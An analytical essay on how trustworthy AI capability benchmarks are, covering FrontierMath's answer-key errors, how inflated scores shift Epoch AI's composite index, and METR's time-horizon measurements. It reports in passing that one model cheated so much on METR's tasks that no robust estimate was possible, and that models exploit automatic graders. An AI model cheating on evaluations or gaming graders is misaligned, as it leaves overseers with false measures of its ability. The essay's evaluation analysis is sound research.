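Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Eighteen months later, in May 2026, it added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final count as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42 per cent of the original 350.

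For a year and a half, people compared leading models on a test in which two of every five problems had a faulty question or answer. The held-out comparisons for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro came before the correction, so they too could have been affected if the two groups of problems had different error rates.

Publishing FrontierMath's problems might not have exposed the errors quickly. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so few people could have checked many of them. Public tests can also go a long time without a thorough audit, as SWE-bench Verified did for about 18 months. But anyone could have audited that test, and an outside group found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Outsiders could check only FrontierMath's sample problems.

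Running a model on a private test sometimes exposes errors in the test. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, it found errors in two problems for which the model should have received credit, and it corrected the scores of several other models too. Such errors are found only if someone looks closely at the answers marked wrong.

Errors in an answer key can help detect leaks. A model that often gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen it, unless the errors are ones that anyone might make. Epoch AI could check how often each model gave the old, incorrect FrontierMath answers, and whether OpenAI's models did so more often on problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

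Another approach is to test models on questions nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 public mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Every model has a budget of $300 per problem.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, about 3 per cent, and the other four systems solved none, so the test can't yet rank those four. Each published solution also uses up a problem. A developer could spend far more than $300 solving some of the problems in advance, then train its next model on the proofs. The proofs would be valid, but the model's later score would overstate what it could do within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that controlled testing doesn't eliminate contamination, since a solution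 may also draw on work already in the literature.

### How to measure the effect of obscurity

The evidence supports keeping test items secret to prevent memorisation, although results on GSM1k suggest that memorising one old public test added little to the leading models' scores. The evidence doesn't show that private tests stay accurate in other ways, and there is almost no evidence on whether little-known tests stay more accurate.

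A common proposal is to publish some of a test's questions and keep the rest private. *thoughts on causal isolation of ai evaluation benchmarks* describes how a higher score on the public questions would then reveal the effect of exposure, provided the others stay private. This comparison can measure memorisation, but if the public questions become famous, developers will practise that kind of task, which will raise scores on the private questions too, and the comparison will miss that effect.

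To measure how being well known affects a benchmark's accuracy, researchers would have to compare whole benchmarks. They could commission 20 new ones in different formats and promote 10 of them, chosen at random, with leaderboards and press coverage, while an outside group quietly ran every new model on all 20. Each benchmark would also need a companion test of the same ability in another form. If scores rose faster on the promoted benchmarks than on the other 10, but scores on the promoted benchmarks' companion tests rose no faster than on the others' companion tests, the extra rise would be inflation that the other 10 had avoided by being little known.

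Such an experiment would be expensive and not very sensitive. If the extra rise varied between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 10 quiet benchmarks with 10 others could reliably distinguish an average difference from chance only if it was about 9 points or more. The quiet benchmarks would also have to stay quiet for a couple of years, so the researchers couldn't publish their most interesting results until the end.

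## How inflated test scores change a composite index

Keeping a test secret or little known does not reliably prevent inflated scores, so any index built from such tests will include some inflation. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's scores are inflated and whether its rivals' scores are inflated on the same tests.

### From points on a test to units on the index

In an index like the ECI, each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that links capability to score. Let s_b be a model's expected score on benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope. One extra unit of capability raises the expected score at a rate of

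g_b = α_b s_b (1 − s_b).

Now suppose the model's actual score on each benchmark is too high by δ_b. The least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used would change the model's estimated capability by whatever amount ΔC makes Σ(δ_b − g_b ΔC)² smallest, which is

ΔC ≈ Σ g_b δ_b / Σ g_b².

This formula holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed, ignores the fit's penalty for extreme values, and works best when the inflation is modest.

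Suppose a model is tested on ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, and would score 50 per cent on each without inflation. Each g_b is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If one score is 10 percentage points too high, ΔC is (0.5 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.25), or 0.02. If all ten scores are 10 points too high, ΔC is 0.2. The amounts of inflation here and in the calculations below are invented for illustration, not estimated from real scores.

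Adding 10 points to one of a model's test scores raises its index by about 0.02 units, which is about two weeks of progress at the paper's historical trend of 0.55 units a year. Adding 10 points to all its scores raises the index by about 0.2 units, or about 4.4 months of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so inflating every score by 10 points could bring the tenth-placed model roughly level with the leader.

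The public ECI uses a different scale, on which 0.02 units is about half a point and 0.2 units is just under 5 points. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 extend roughly 3 points either way, so a half-point error would go unnoticed. A 5-point error would be serious, but the interval wouldn't reveal it. Intervals widen when a model's scores are inconsistent with one another, and the same inflation on every test leaves them consistent.

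A single score affects a model's index more when the model has few scores. For a model with only four benchmark scores, the minimum for the public index, 10 extra points on one test would add 0.05 units, or about a month of progress.

Holding difficulties fixed is reasonable when only one model's scores are inflated and many others have taken the same tests. If 50 models with mid-range scores have taken a benchmark and one of them gains 10 points, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by only about 0.004 units. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers some indirect support. It estimated the difficulty of individual test questions from 12 models' answers, then re-estimated it 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. However, a correlation can't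 detect a shift that affects every question equally. A new benchmark that only five models have taken would also be much easier to distort.

### Tests near the ceiling

Under the same formula, inflating the score on a nearly saturated test has little effect on the index. Suppose the model's uninflated score on one of the ten benchmarks is 95 per cent instead of 50. For that test, g_b is only 0.095, and inflation can add at most 5 points. A false perfect score would therefore add only 0.002 units to the index, a tenth of the effect of 10 extra points on a mid-range test.

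In the simplified version of the ECI used in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's capability to within about 0.75 ECI points either way, but a score of 95 per cent determines it only to within about 4 points.

A test's influence therefore changes as models improve. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on the public scale, about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Under the formula, an inflated point on ARC-AGI has about 2.6 times as much influence as one on WeirdML for a model near 145. A model at 160 should score about 96 per cent on ARC-AGI and 76 per cent on WeirdML. At that level, an inflated point on WeirdML has about 1.6 times as much influence as one on ARC-AGI.

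The current ECI provides less protection near the ceiling, because it no longer uses least squares. Epoch AI now assumes that the noise in a benchmark's scores shrinks as the expected score s approaches 0 or 100 per cent:

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(s(1 − s)).

Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50 per cent. Near the ceiling, the flatter curve reduces a score's influence on the index, but the lower noise increases it. For small changes the two effects roughly cancel, so an extra point at 95 per cent moves the index about as much as one at 50 per cent.

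Scores very close to 100 per cent have even more influence, because the new fit effectively uses the odds of success. A rise from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises those odds from 19:1 to 999:1. The table compares the two methods for the ten-benchmark model, assuming every benchmark has the same noise, with a standard deviation of 10 points at a score of 50 per cent. The right-hand column is approximate.

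| Change in one of the ten scores | Added capability, least squares | Added capability, current type of fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95% to 99% | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 95% to 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The current method clips perfect scores to 99.9 per cent, so a false one would have about twice the effect of 10 extra points in the middle of the range. Tim H's complaint about the clipping value matters because clipping to 99 per cent would cut that effect by more than half. Epoch AI keeps near-perfect scores in the fit for any model that qualifies for the index.

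### Four patterns of inflation

The effect on the index also depends on which other models' scores rise. The table uses the same ten benchmarks and adds an equal-weight average for comparison.

| Who gains 10 points | Least-squares index | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| One model, on one test | Model rises by 0.02 units | Model rises by 1 point |
| One developer's models, on all ten tests | Its models rise by 0.2 units | Its models rise by 10 points |
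| All models, on one test | Models stay where they are, and the test looks 0.2 units easier | All models rise by 1 point |
| Newer models, on all ten tests | Newer models rise by 0.2 units | Newer models rise by 10 points |

If one model's score on one test is inflated, the distortion is mostly limited to that test, but it could still decide a close ranking. On the paper's scale, o3 and o4-mini are 0.04 units apart, so an extra 10 points on each of two tests would be enough to bring the lower-ranked model level with the other.

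When one developer inflates its scores on many tests, all its models look better relative to its rivals' models than they are. If the inflation is the same for each generation, the developer's rate of progress will still look right, because a constant error doesn't change the slope of a line. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, and warns that the index may therefore understate how far these models are behind. If such a model appears to trail the leader by 4 ECI points, but its scores are 5 percentage points more inflated on every test in the example, the true gap would be about 6.4 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the lag would be about five and a half months instead of three and a half.

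Inflated scores for one of the two models that set the public scale would change the gaps between other models. GPT-5's ECI is 150 by definition, so it would stay at 150 however inflated its scores were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, and the two are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale. If 0.2 of those units came from inflation in GPT-5's scores, the gaps between all other models would shrink by about a quarter on the public scale. The order of those models wouldn't change, and neither would the ratio of one year's progress to another's.

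If all models gain equally on one test, the fit can account for the higher scores by lowering the test's estimated difficulty. In the example, the estimate falls by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 units and no model's estimated capability changes. Comparisons between models should not reflect such a gain, but anyone who uses the difficulty estimate to judge the task will think the task is easier than it is.

"Equally" here means by the same amount on the difficulty scale, which can be a different number of percentage points for different models. A drop of 0.2 units in difficulty raises an expected score of 50 per cent by 10 points but one of 10 per cent by only 4. If a leaked answer key added exactly 10 points to every model's score, the fit would have to change the slope as well as the difficulty, and some of the error would end up in the capability estimates.

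A weighted average can't adjust a test's difficulty. If w_b is the weight on benchmark b, the average rises by

ΔI = Σ w_b δ_b,

whatever the model's score was and whatever happened to other models. A gain shared by all models leaves their order unchanged, but it looks like progress to anyone comparing this year's average with last year's.

One advantage of the average is that one model's inflated score can't affect another model's number. Another is that its weights can make it more relevant to a customer. In Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers fields such as law and healthcare, the weights depend on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in the field.

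### When newer models gain the most

If newer models have more inflated scores than older ones, the index will overstate the rate of progress. Suppose true capability rises by 0.55 units a year, but inflation on all ten tests starts to grow by 10 percentage points a year. That adds 0.2 units a year, so measured progress rises to 0.75 units a year, an apparent speed-up of 36 per cent.

To make progress look twice as fast, inflation would have to grow by 27 or 28 points a year on every test. That could conceivably happen on one leaked benchmark, but it would be hard to sustain across dozens. Inflation could much more easily make a 1.6-fold acceleration look like a twofold one, and that difference would be enough to affect a threshold like Anthropic's.

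Inflation can also build up over time, even if no score is ever more than 10 points too high, because the index compares old and new models through a chain of tests. Suppose each benchmark is accurate in its first year, when developers have had no time to train towards it, but overstates the newest models' ability by the equivalent of 0.2 units in its second year. It then saturates, and a new benchmark replaces it.

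| Year of model | True capability | Benchmark shared with the previous year's model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | A, now a year old | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.10 | B, now a year old | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.65 | C, now a year old | 2.25 |

The year 2 model's score on benchmark A is inflated, so its estimated capability is 0.2 units too high. The model is then tested on benchmark B, while B is still accurate. Because the fit has overestimated the model, it also overestimates B's difficulty. The year 3 model's estimate is then too high both because B is rated harder than it is and because the model's own score on B is inflated. By year 4 the total error is 0.6 units, more than a year of real progress.

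Real benchmarks overlap much more than this, so the error should build up more slowly. Running older models on new tests would help stop the buildup. If the year 1 model were also run on benchmark B in B's first year, B would compare years 1 and 3 directly, and the error in that comparison would be 0.2 units instead of 0.4. But an old model may score close to zero on a new test, which makes it hard to tell how far behind the model is. Some old models are also no longer available.

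### Why more tests remove only some errors

An index with 59 benchmarks is harder to distort than a single test if the errors vary independently from test to test. If one model is a bit lucky on a science test and another has seen a few answers to a programming test, such differences tend to even out over many tests.

Errors that affect all the tests in the same direction don't even out. Let the inflation on each test be u + v_b, where u is the same on every test and v_b varies independently. If u has a standard deviation of τ across models and v_b has one of ω, then with n similar tests the standard deviation of the error in the index is

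√(τ² + ω²/n) / g.

Suppose τ is 3 percentage points, ω is 6 points, and g is 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| Number of tests | Error from independent differences alone, in units | Error with the shared part included, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.060 |

Going from 10 tests to 40 halves the independent error but reduces the total error by only about a tenth. The remaining 0.06 units of error equals a bit more than a month of progress.

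Averaging doesn't completely cancel inflation, even when it is independent across tests, because gaming nearly always raises scores. If developers inflate each test score independently by 0 to 10 points, the average over many tests will be about 5 points too high. This doesn't matter when comparing two models with the same inflation, but it does when comparing either of them with an older model whose scores aren't inflated.

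Several kinds of gaming can plausibly affect many tests at once. Practice at answering multiple-choice questions helps on every multiple-choice test, and a model that has learned to exploit automatic graders may do so in any programming environment. A developer that always publishes its best score from several settings will raise most of the scores it reports.

Correlations between test scores don't show how much of the inflation is shared across tests. Epoch AI compared benchmarks that had enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Either real general ability or a general skill at taking tests would produce correlations like these. The figures do suggest that a benchmark from a new category isn't completely independent evidence.

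### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding tests can make an index easier to distort if the new tests repeat old ones. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight in the fit without adding any new answers.

In the ten-benchmark example, suppose the inflated test is split into two tests, each with half the questions and each 10 points too high. There are now 11 benchmarks and two inflated scores, so ΔC rises from 0.02 to (2 × 0.05) / (11 × 0.25), or about 0.036. Splitting an accurate test instead would make the inflated one count for less.

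This happens because the index uses one average score per benchmark, however many questions the benchmark has. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to individual questions instead, so that an arbitrary split would no longer matter. But question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks, and the fit would need an extra term for errors shared by all the questions in a benchmark. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions, and a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions has an advantage on all of them. Without the extra term, the fit would treat them as 16,000 independent pieces of evidence and greatly understate the uncertainty.

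To avoid double counting, Epoch AI's index uses only the corrected score when a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of a FrontierMath test. But it has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The separate entries are useful because the newer tests are harder and help to distinguish stronger models. Still, training on abstract puzzles or computer use could raise both scores in a pair.

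### Fixes that change the fit

The easiest pattern to correct is a single score that doesn't match the rest. Least squares gives large errors a lot of influence because it squares them. A robust fit reduces that influence, for example by minimising the sum of the absolute errors. In the worked example, nine tests place the model at its true capability and one places it 0.2 units higher. Minimising the absolute errors would give the true capability.

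The robust fit does worse than least squares when most scores are inflated. If six of the ten tests were 10 points too high, least squares would raise the model's index score by 0.12 units, but the robust fit would match the six inflated scores and raise it by the full 0.2. It would treat the four accurate scores as outliers.

A robust fit would also ignore some real skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, but one high score isn't enough to determine, by any statistical method, whether a model is good at programming or has seen the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, highly specialised models may already get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their field. Ignoring their best results would lower those scores further.

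Another option is to keep a suspect test but give it less weight. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who use their method could give more weight to benchmarks they find reliable, or choose a smaller set of benchmarks. Halving the weight of the inflated test in the example would roughly halve the error, from 0.02 to about 0.01. Reducing the weight helps if only a few known tests are inflated, whether one model has gained or many have.

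However, someone has to decide which tests to trust, and without published reasons for those choices, adjustable weights give whoever builds the index another way to move the result. Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews, launched in October 2026, audits benchmark quality and could provide such reasons. Lowering a test's weight also discards information, since a flawed test may still separate weaker models well.

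In the current ECI, Epoch AI estimates the noise of each benchmark from the data, so a test on which many models do unexpectedly well or badly automatically counts for less. But the method can't detect inflation that follows a smooth pattern. If every new model gains about as much from gaming a test as it would from a modest increase in ability, the scores will fit the curve closely and the test will keep its full weight.

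### Fixes that change the inputs

Replacing old components is a better way to deal with tests that developers have had years to practise on. But it removes some of the links between old and new models, which can make accumulated errors harder to find. The difficulty of a very hard new test is also uncertain.

Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the index each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95 per cent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the overall trend doesn't seem to depend on one or two benchmarks. But if newer models had inflated scores on most of the benchmarks, removing some at random would leave most of that inflation in place.

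Limiting the use of developers' self-reported scores is the most direct defence against selective reporting. It also helps against developers running their models under unusually favourable conditions. Ho and colleagues took a related precaution by excluding software set-ups built for a single benchmark, because these would misrepresent general capability.

The public ECI has little left to gain from replacing developers' own scores with independent results, because it uses developers' scores mainly for older benchmarks. Removing these scores would weaken the link to early models, many of which have few other results. Running more tests independently costs money and takes time, so a new model might have to wait longer for a rating. Independent testing also doesn't correct for contamination or practice, because a model that has learned the answers will reproduce them no matter who runs the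 test.

None of these changes can remove inflation that looks exactly like ability. Suppose inflation raises the scores of a developer's models on every test by exactly as much as 0.2 extra units of capability would. The curve then fits the inflated scores as well as it would fit honest ones, and changing the weights gives the same answer, because every test overstates the models' capability by the same 0.2 units. An index-maker could detect the difference only with evidence from outside those scores, such as results on a new kind of task or a record of how the models got their answers.

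## Checking whether a rising index reflects real ability

The most direct outside check on a test score is to give a new version of the same test. Researchers tried this with tests based on photographs before GSM1k was built to do it for school mathematics.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

In 2012, a neural network won the image-recognition benchmark based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The win set off what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution". Researchers then spent years tuning models against the same test images, so some of their apparent progress could have been luck with those images.

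For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

But the order of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. The newest and best models tended to lose a little less accuracy than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores.

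Much of the drop came from the remake itself, even though the replication was unusually careful. The team had tried to choose new photographs whose labels people agreed with as often as they had for the old ones, but its measurements of agreement were noisy. Some photographs got in because their scores were too high by chance, and these were harder than their scores indicated. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this and left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, roughly a third, unexplained.

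The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, argues that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. A score depends on accidental features of a test, such as how clear its photographs are. If those features raise or lower every model's score by about the same amount, they cancel out when models are compared.

This worked for ImageNet partly because the competing models had mostly learned from the same training photographs. Language-model developers choose their own data, so accidental features of a test can help one model far more than another. On GSM1k, the leading models kept their scores, while some lesser-known models scored substantially lower. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer models the same preparation, most of the newer models' lead disappeared. Hardt's argument is therefore most reliable for models with similar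 preparation, such as successive models from one developer, and least reliable for comparing a large laboratory's models with those of a small one that has trained hard on a few well-known tests.

Some uses of an index require more than a correct ranking. A customer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better, but a forecaster needs to know how large the gains are, and a threshold like Anthropic's depends on the ratio between two rates of progress.

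### Scores that don't fit the curve

Replication takes months, but anyone with the published scores can look for results that don't match the rest of a model's record. The gap is called a residual:

residual = actual score − σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

If the index predicts 60 per cent on a programming test and the model scores 72, the residual is 12 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, as did the Gemini models on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read these positive residuals as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code, and Google DeepMind more on images.

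Gaming and specialisation can produce the same residuals, but related tests can help distinguish them. A model that is good at programming should also have positive residuals on new programming tests, including ones with unfamiliar languages and formats. If it stands out only on an old public test, memorised answers or narrow practice become more likely explanations.

The method also can't detect a gain that all models share, because the fit absorbs it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all memorised some of the material in SWE-bench Verified, but the residuals show only that Claude did better on this test, relative to its other scores, than its rivals did.

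Residuals also understate inflation when a model has few scores, because an inflated score raises the prediction it is compared with. If one score for the ten-benchmark model from the previous section is 10 points too high, the fit raises the model's capability by 0.02 units and every prediction by about 1 point. The inflated test then has a residual of 9 points, and each of the others has a residual of −1. With only four benchmarks, the residuals would be 7.5 and −2.5 points. It is better to leave the suspicious test out, refit the index and then predict the missing score.

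Separate indices for different fields allow a rougher version of the same check. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, 6 points above its software engineering score. That gap equals about five months of recent progress. These figures don't show whether Astra was especially good at mathematics or especially well prepared for mathematics tests.

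### Predicting a measure outside the index

If an index captures real ability, it should predict results that its makers didn't use to build it. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest.

R² measures how accurate such predictions are. A value of 1 means they are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

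| What the prediction used | R² on the remaining models |
|---|---|
| Capability estimated from all the benchmarks | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath alone | 0.97, from about 10 models in total |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| Median of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified alone, LiveBench alone | Below 0 |

SWE-bench Verified's failure here is surprising, since METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Flawed tasks, inflated scores or chance may have contributed. Six of the 18 single benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the combined estimate had. The 0.85 comes from only about ten held-out models.

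The fitted line gives

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C_m − 4.58).

The line gives GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, about 4 minutes and GPT-5, with 2.65, about 3 hours. Both figures match the METR estimates that the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Some of that agreement is automatic if those models were used to fit the line.

The models' different release dates also explain some of the index's correlation with METR's results, as they do for the correlation between benchmarks. Almost anything that rose steadily between 2023 and 2025 would have predicted those results fairly well. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be a more demanding test.

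The time horizon is also a well-known measure that developers have reasons to raise, and METR couldn't get a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Training that improves performance on self-contained software tasks could raise both the index and the time horizon, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of ability at other work. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in the ECI, so anyone repeating the check would need to remove them first.

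### METR's longer tasks

A new set of tasks makes a better test, because neither the index nor the line was fitted to it. METR needed new tasks anyway, because its existing ones could no longer measure the strongest models precisely. In January 2026 it had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

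In November METR published results on harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

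The line Ho and colleagues drew between ECI and time horizon still fits these figures well. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, it implies that the time horizon should double about every 3.8 months. For Astra's ECI of 166, it predicts about 36 hours, not far from METR's highest figure of 27 hours. If developers had raised the component scores without improving their models at software work, the line should have predicted much longer time horizons than METR found. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has since changed both its fitting method and its benchmarks.

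METR's hours are uncertain too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few programmers would take a month off to do it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's time horizon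 doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 27-hour tasks. The rise from 1 hour to 27 would look like 4.75 doublings when only 3.75 are real, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months should be about 4.6. The bias could also make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, who would finish them faster than typical programmers would.

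The uneven relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI is less of a problem at these task lengths. Fithian found that the relation is close to linear outside a flat stretch below 30 minutes, at least on METR's older tasks.

### Work that is hard to score

All of METR's time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so the index and the time horizon may both be good at measuring the kind of work easiest to improve.

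METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs did improve somewhat, as METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar" and those from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are so few tasks of this kind that it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them, and METR's Matt Putz expects that to remain difficult.

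Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons (the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time) from such data with those extrapolated from the ECI. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

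Impossible requests could explain part of this. Employees sometimes ask for things no model could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the request is unclear. Suppose 15 per cent of requests are like this, whatever their length. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. If a model's 80 per cent time horizon would normally be a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, the impossible requests would make it a twenty-fifth instead. That fivefold reduction still leaves a gap of more than sixfold at OpenAI. If 20 per cent of requests were impossible, the model couldn't reach 80 per cent at any length.

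A constant share of impossible requests would lower the time horizon without slowing its growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Employees may give better models harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement. These data are still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour time horizon can take over three days of someone's job.

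Gaps between a model's benchmark scores and its performance on a different kind of work are weaker evidence of gaming. A model can be as good at well-specified software tasks as its scores imply and still struggle with an office request that depends on unwritten context. In that case the scores are accurate, but it is a mistake to assume they apply to office work.

A randomised experiment can measure how useful a newer model is without relying on what people choose to ask of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment kept better researchers from picking the better model. But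 this was a pilot with a single task, and its outcome, the program's running time, is among the easiest results in AI research to check.

### Proofs that nobody had before

Solutions to open mathematical problems avoid several weaknesses of test scores. There is no answer key to leak, and a proof checker will reject an incomplete argument, even a persuasive one.

AI systems have now produced several such answers. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a computer-checked version of the proof alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked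 on that conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. As recently as August, Epoch AI had described AI's mathematical insights as the sort people regularly have.

These proofs make it very unlikely that high mathematics scores come mostly from leaked answers or practised formats. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. That also makes specialisation a better explanation than gaming for Astra's high index value in mathematics, though it doesn't show that every point of the score is sound.

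The proofs are weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds. A developer can announce the problems its models solved without listing the ones they failed on, and may have used an unreleased model or a very large budget. A fixed list of problems helps because it shows the failures too. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved two of 68 open problems on a budget of $300 per problem, so a customer with an open problem and a similar budget should still expect to fail.

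They also give little evidence about work whose answers can't be checked as cleanly. METR's results suggest that a model that can prove a famous conjecture may be poor at choosing a research direction or designing an evaluation. It may also be poor at learning from experience. Epoch AI had models play a long strategic board game repeatedly, and as of August they had improved little, if at all, between attempts.

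### Claims that progress has sped up

Even if an index measures ability well, its trend can appear to change by chance. Ho and colleagues checked how often their method would report an acceleration that hadn't happened. They simulated models whose ability rose at a steady rate, gave them noisy benchmark scores, and fitted two joined straight lines to the resulting index. The method chose where the lines met and reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

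The method gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulated cases on average, ranging from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Using the method to select the breakpoint probably contributed, because it can select the point where chance makes the change look largest. When the simulated models' pace of improvement did double, the method usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels.

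With so many false alarms, a positive result should change a reader's mind only a little. If a reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method catches 90 per cent of real doublings, a positive result raises that chance to about 37 per cent. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, 14 per cent, the chance would rise only to about 62 per cent. The simulations also left out gaming, which would add further false alarms if it inflated scores more over time.

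Ho and colleagues call the method useful for flagging possible accelerations but say it needs other evidence. On real data, it detected a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of 2. METR's time horizons gave some independent support, since their doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold acceleration. Epoch AI also found faster progress on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

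METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 on the AECI, assumes progress became steadily faster. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the same scores and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits them well. Both versions include a real acceleration, but they give different forecasts. More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions, since METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

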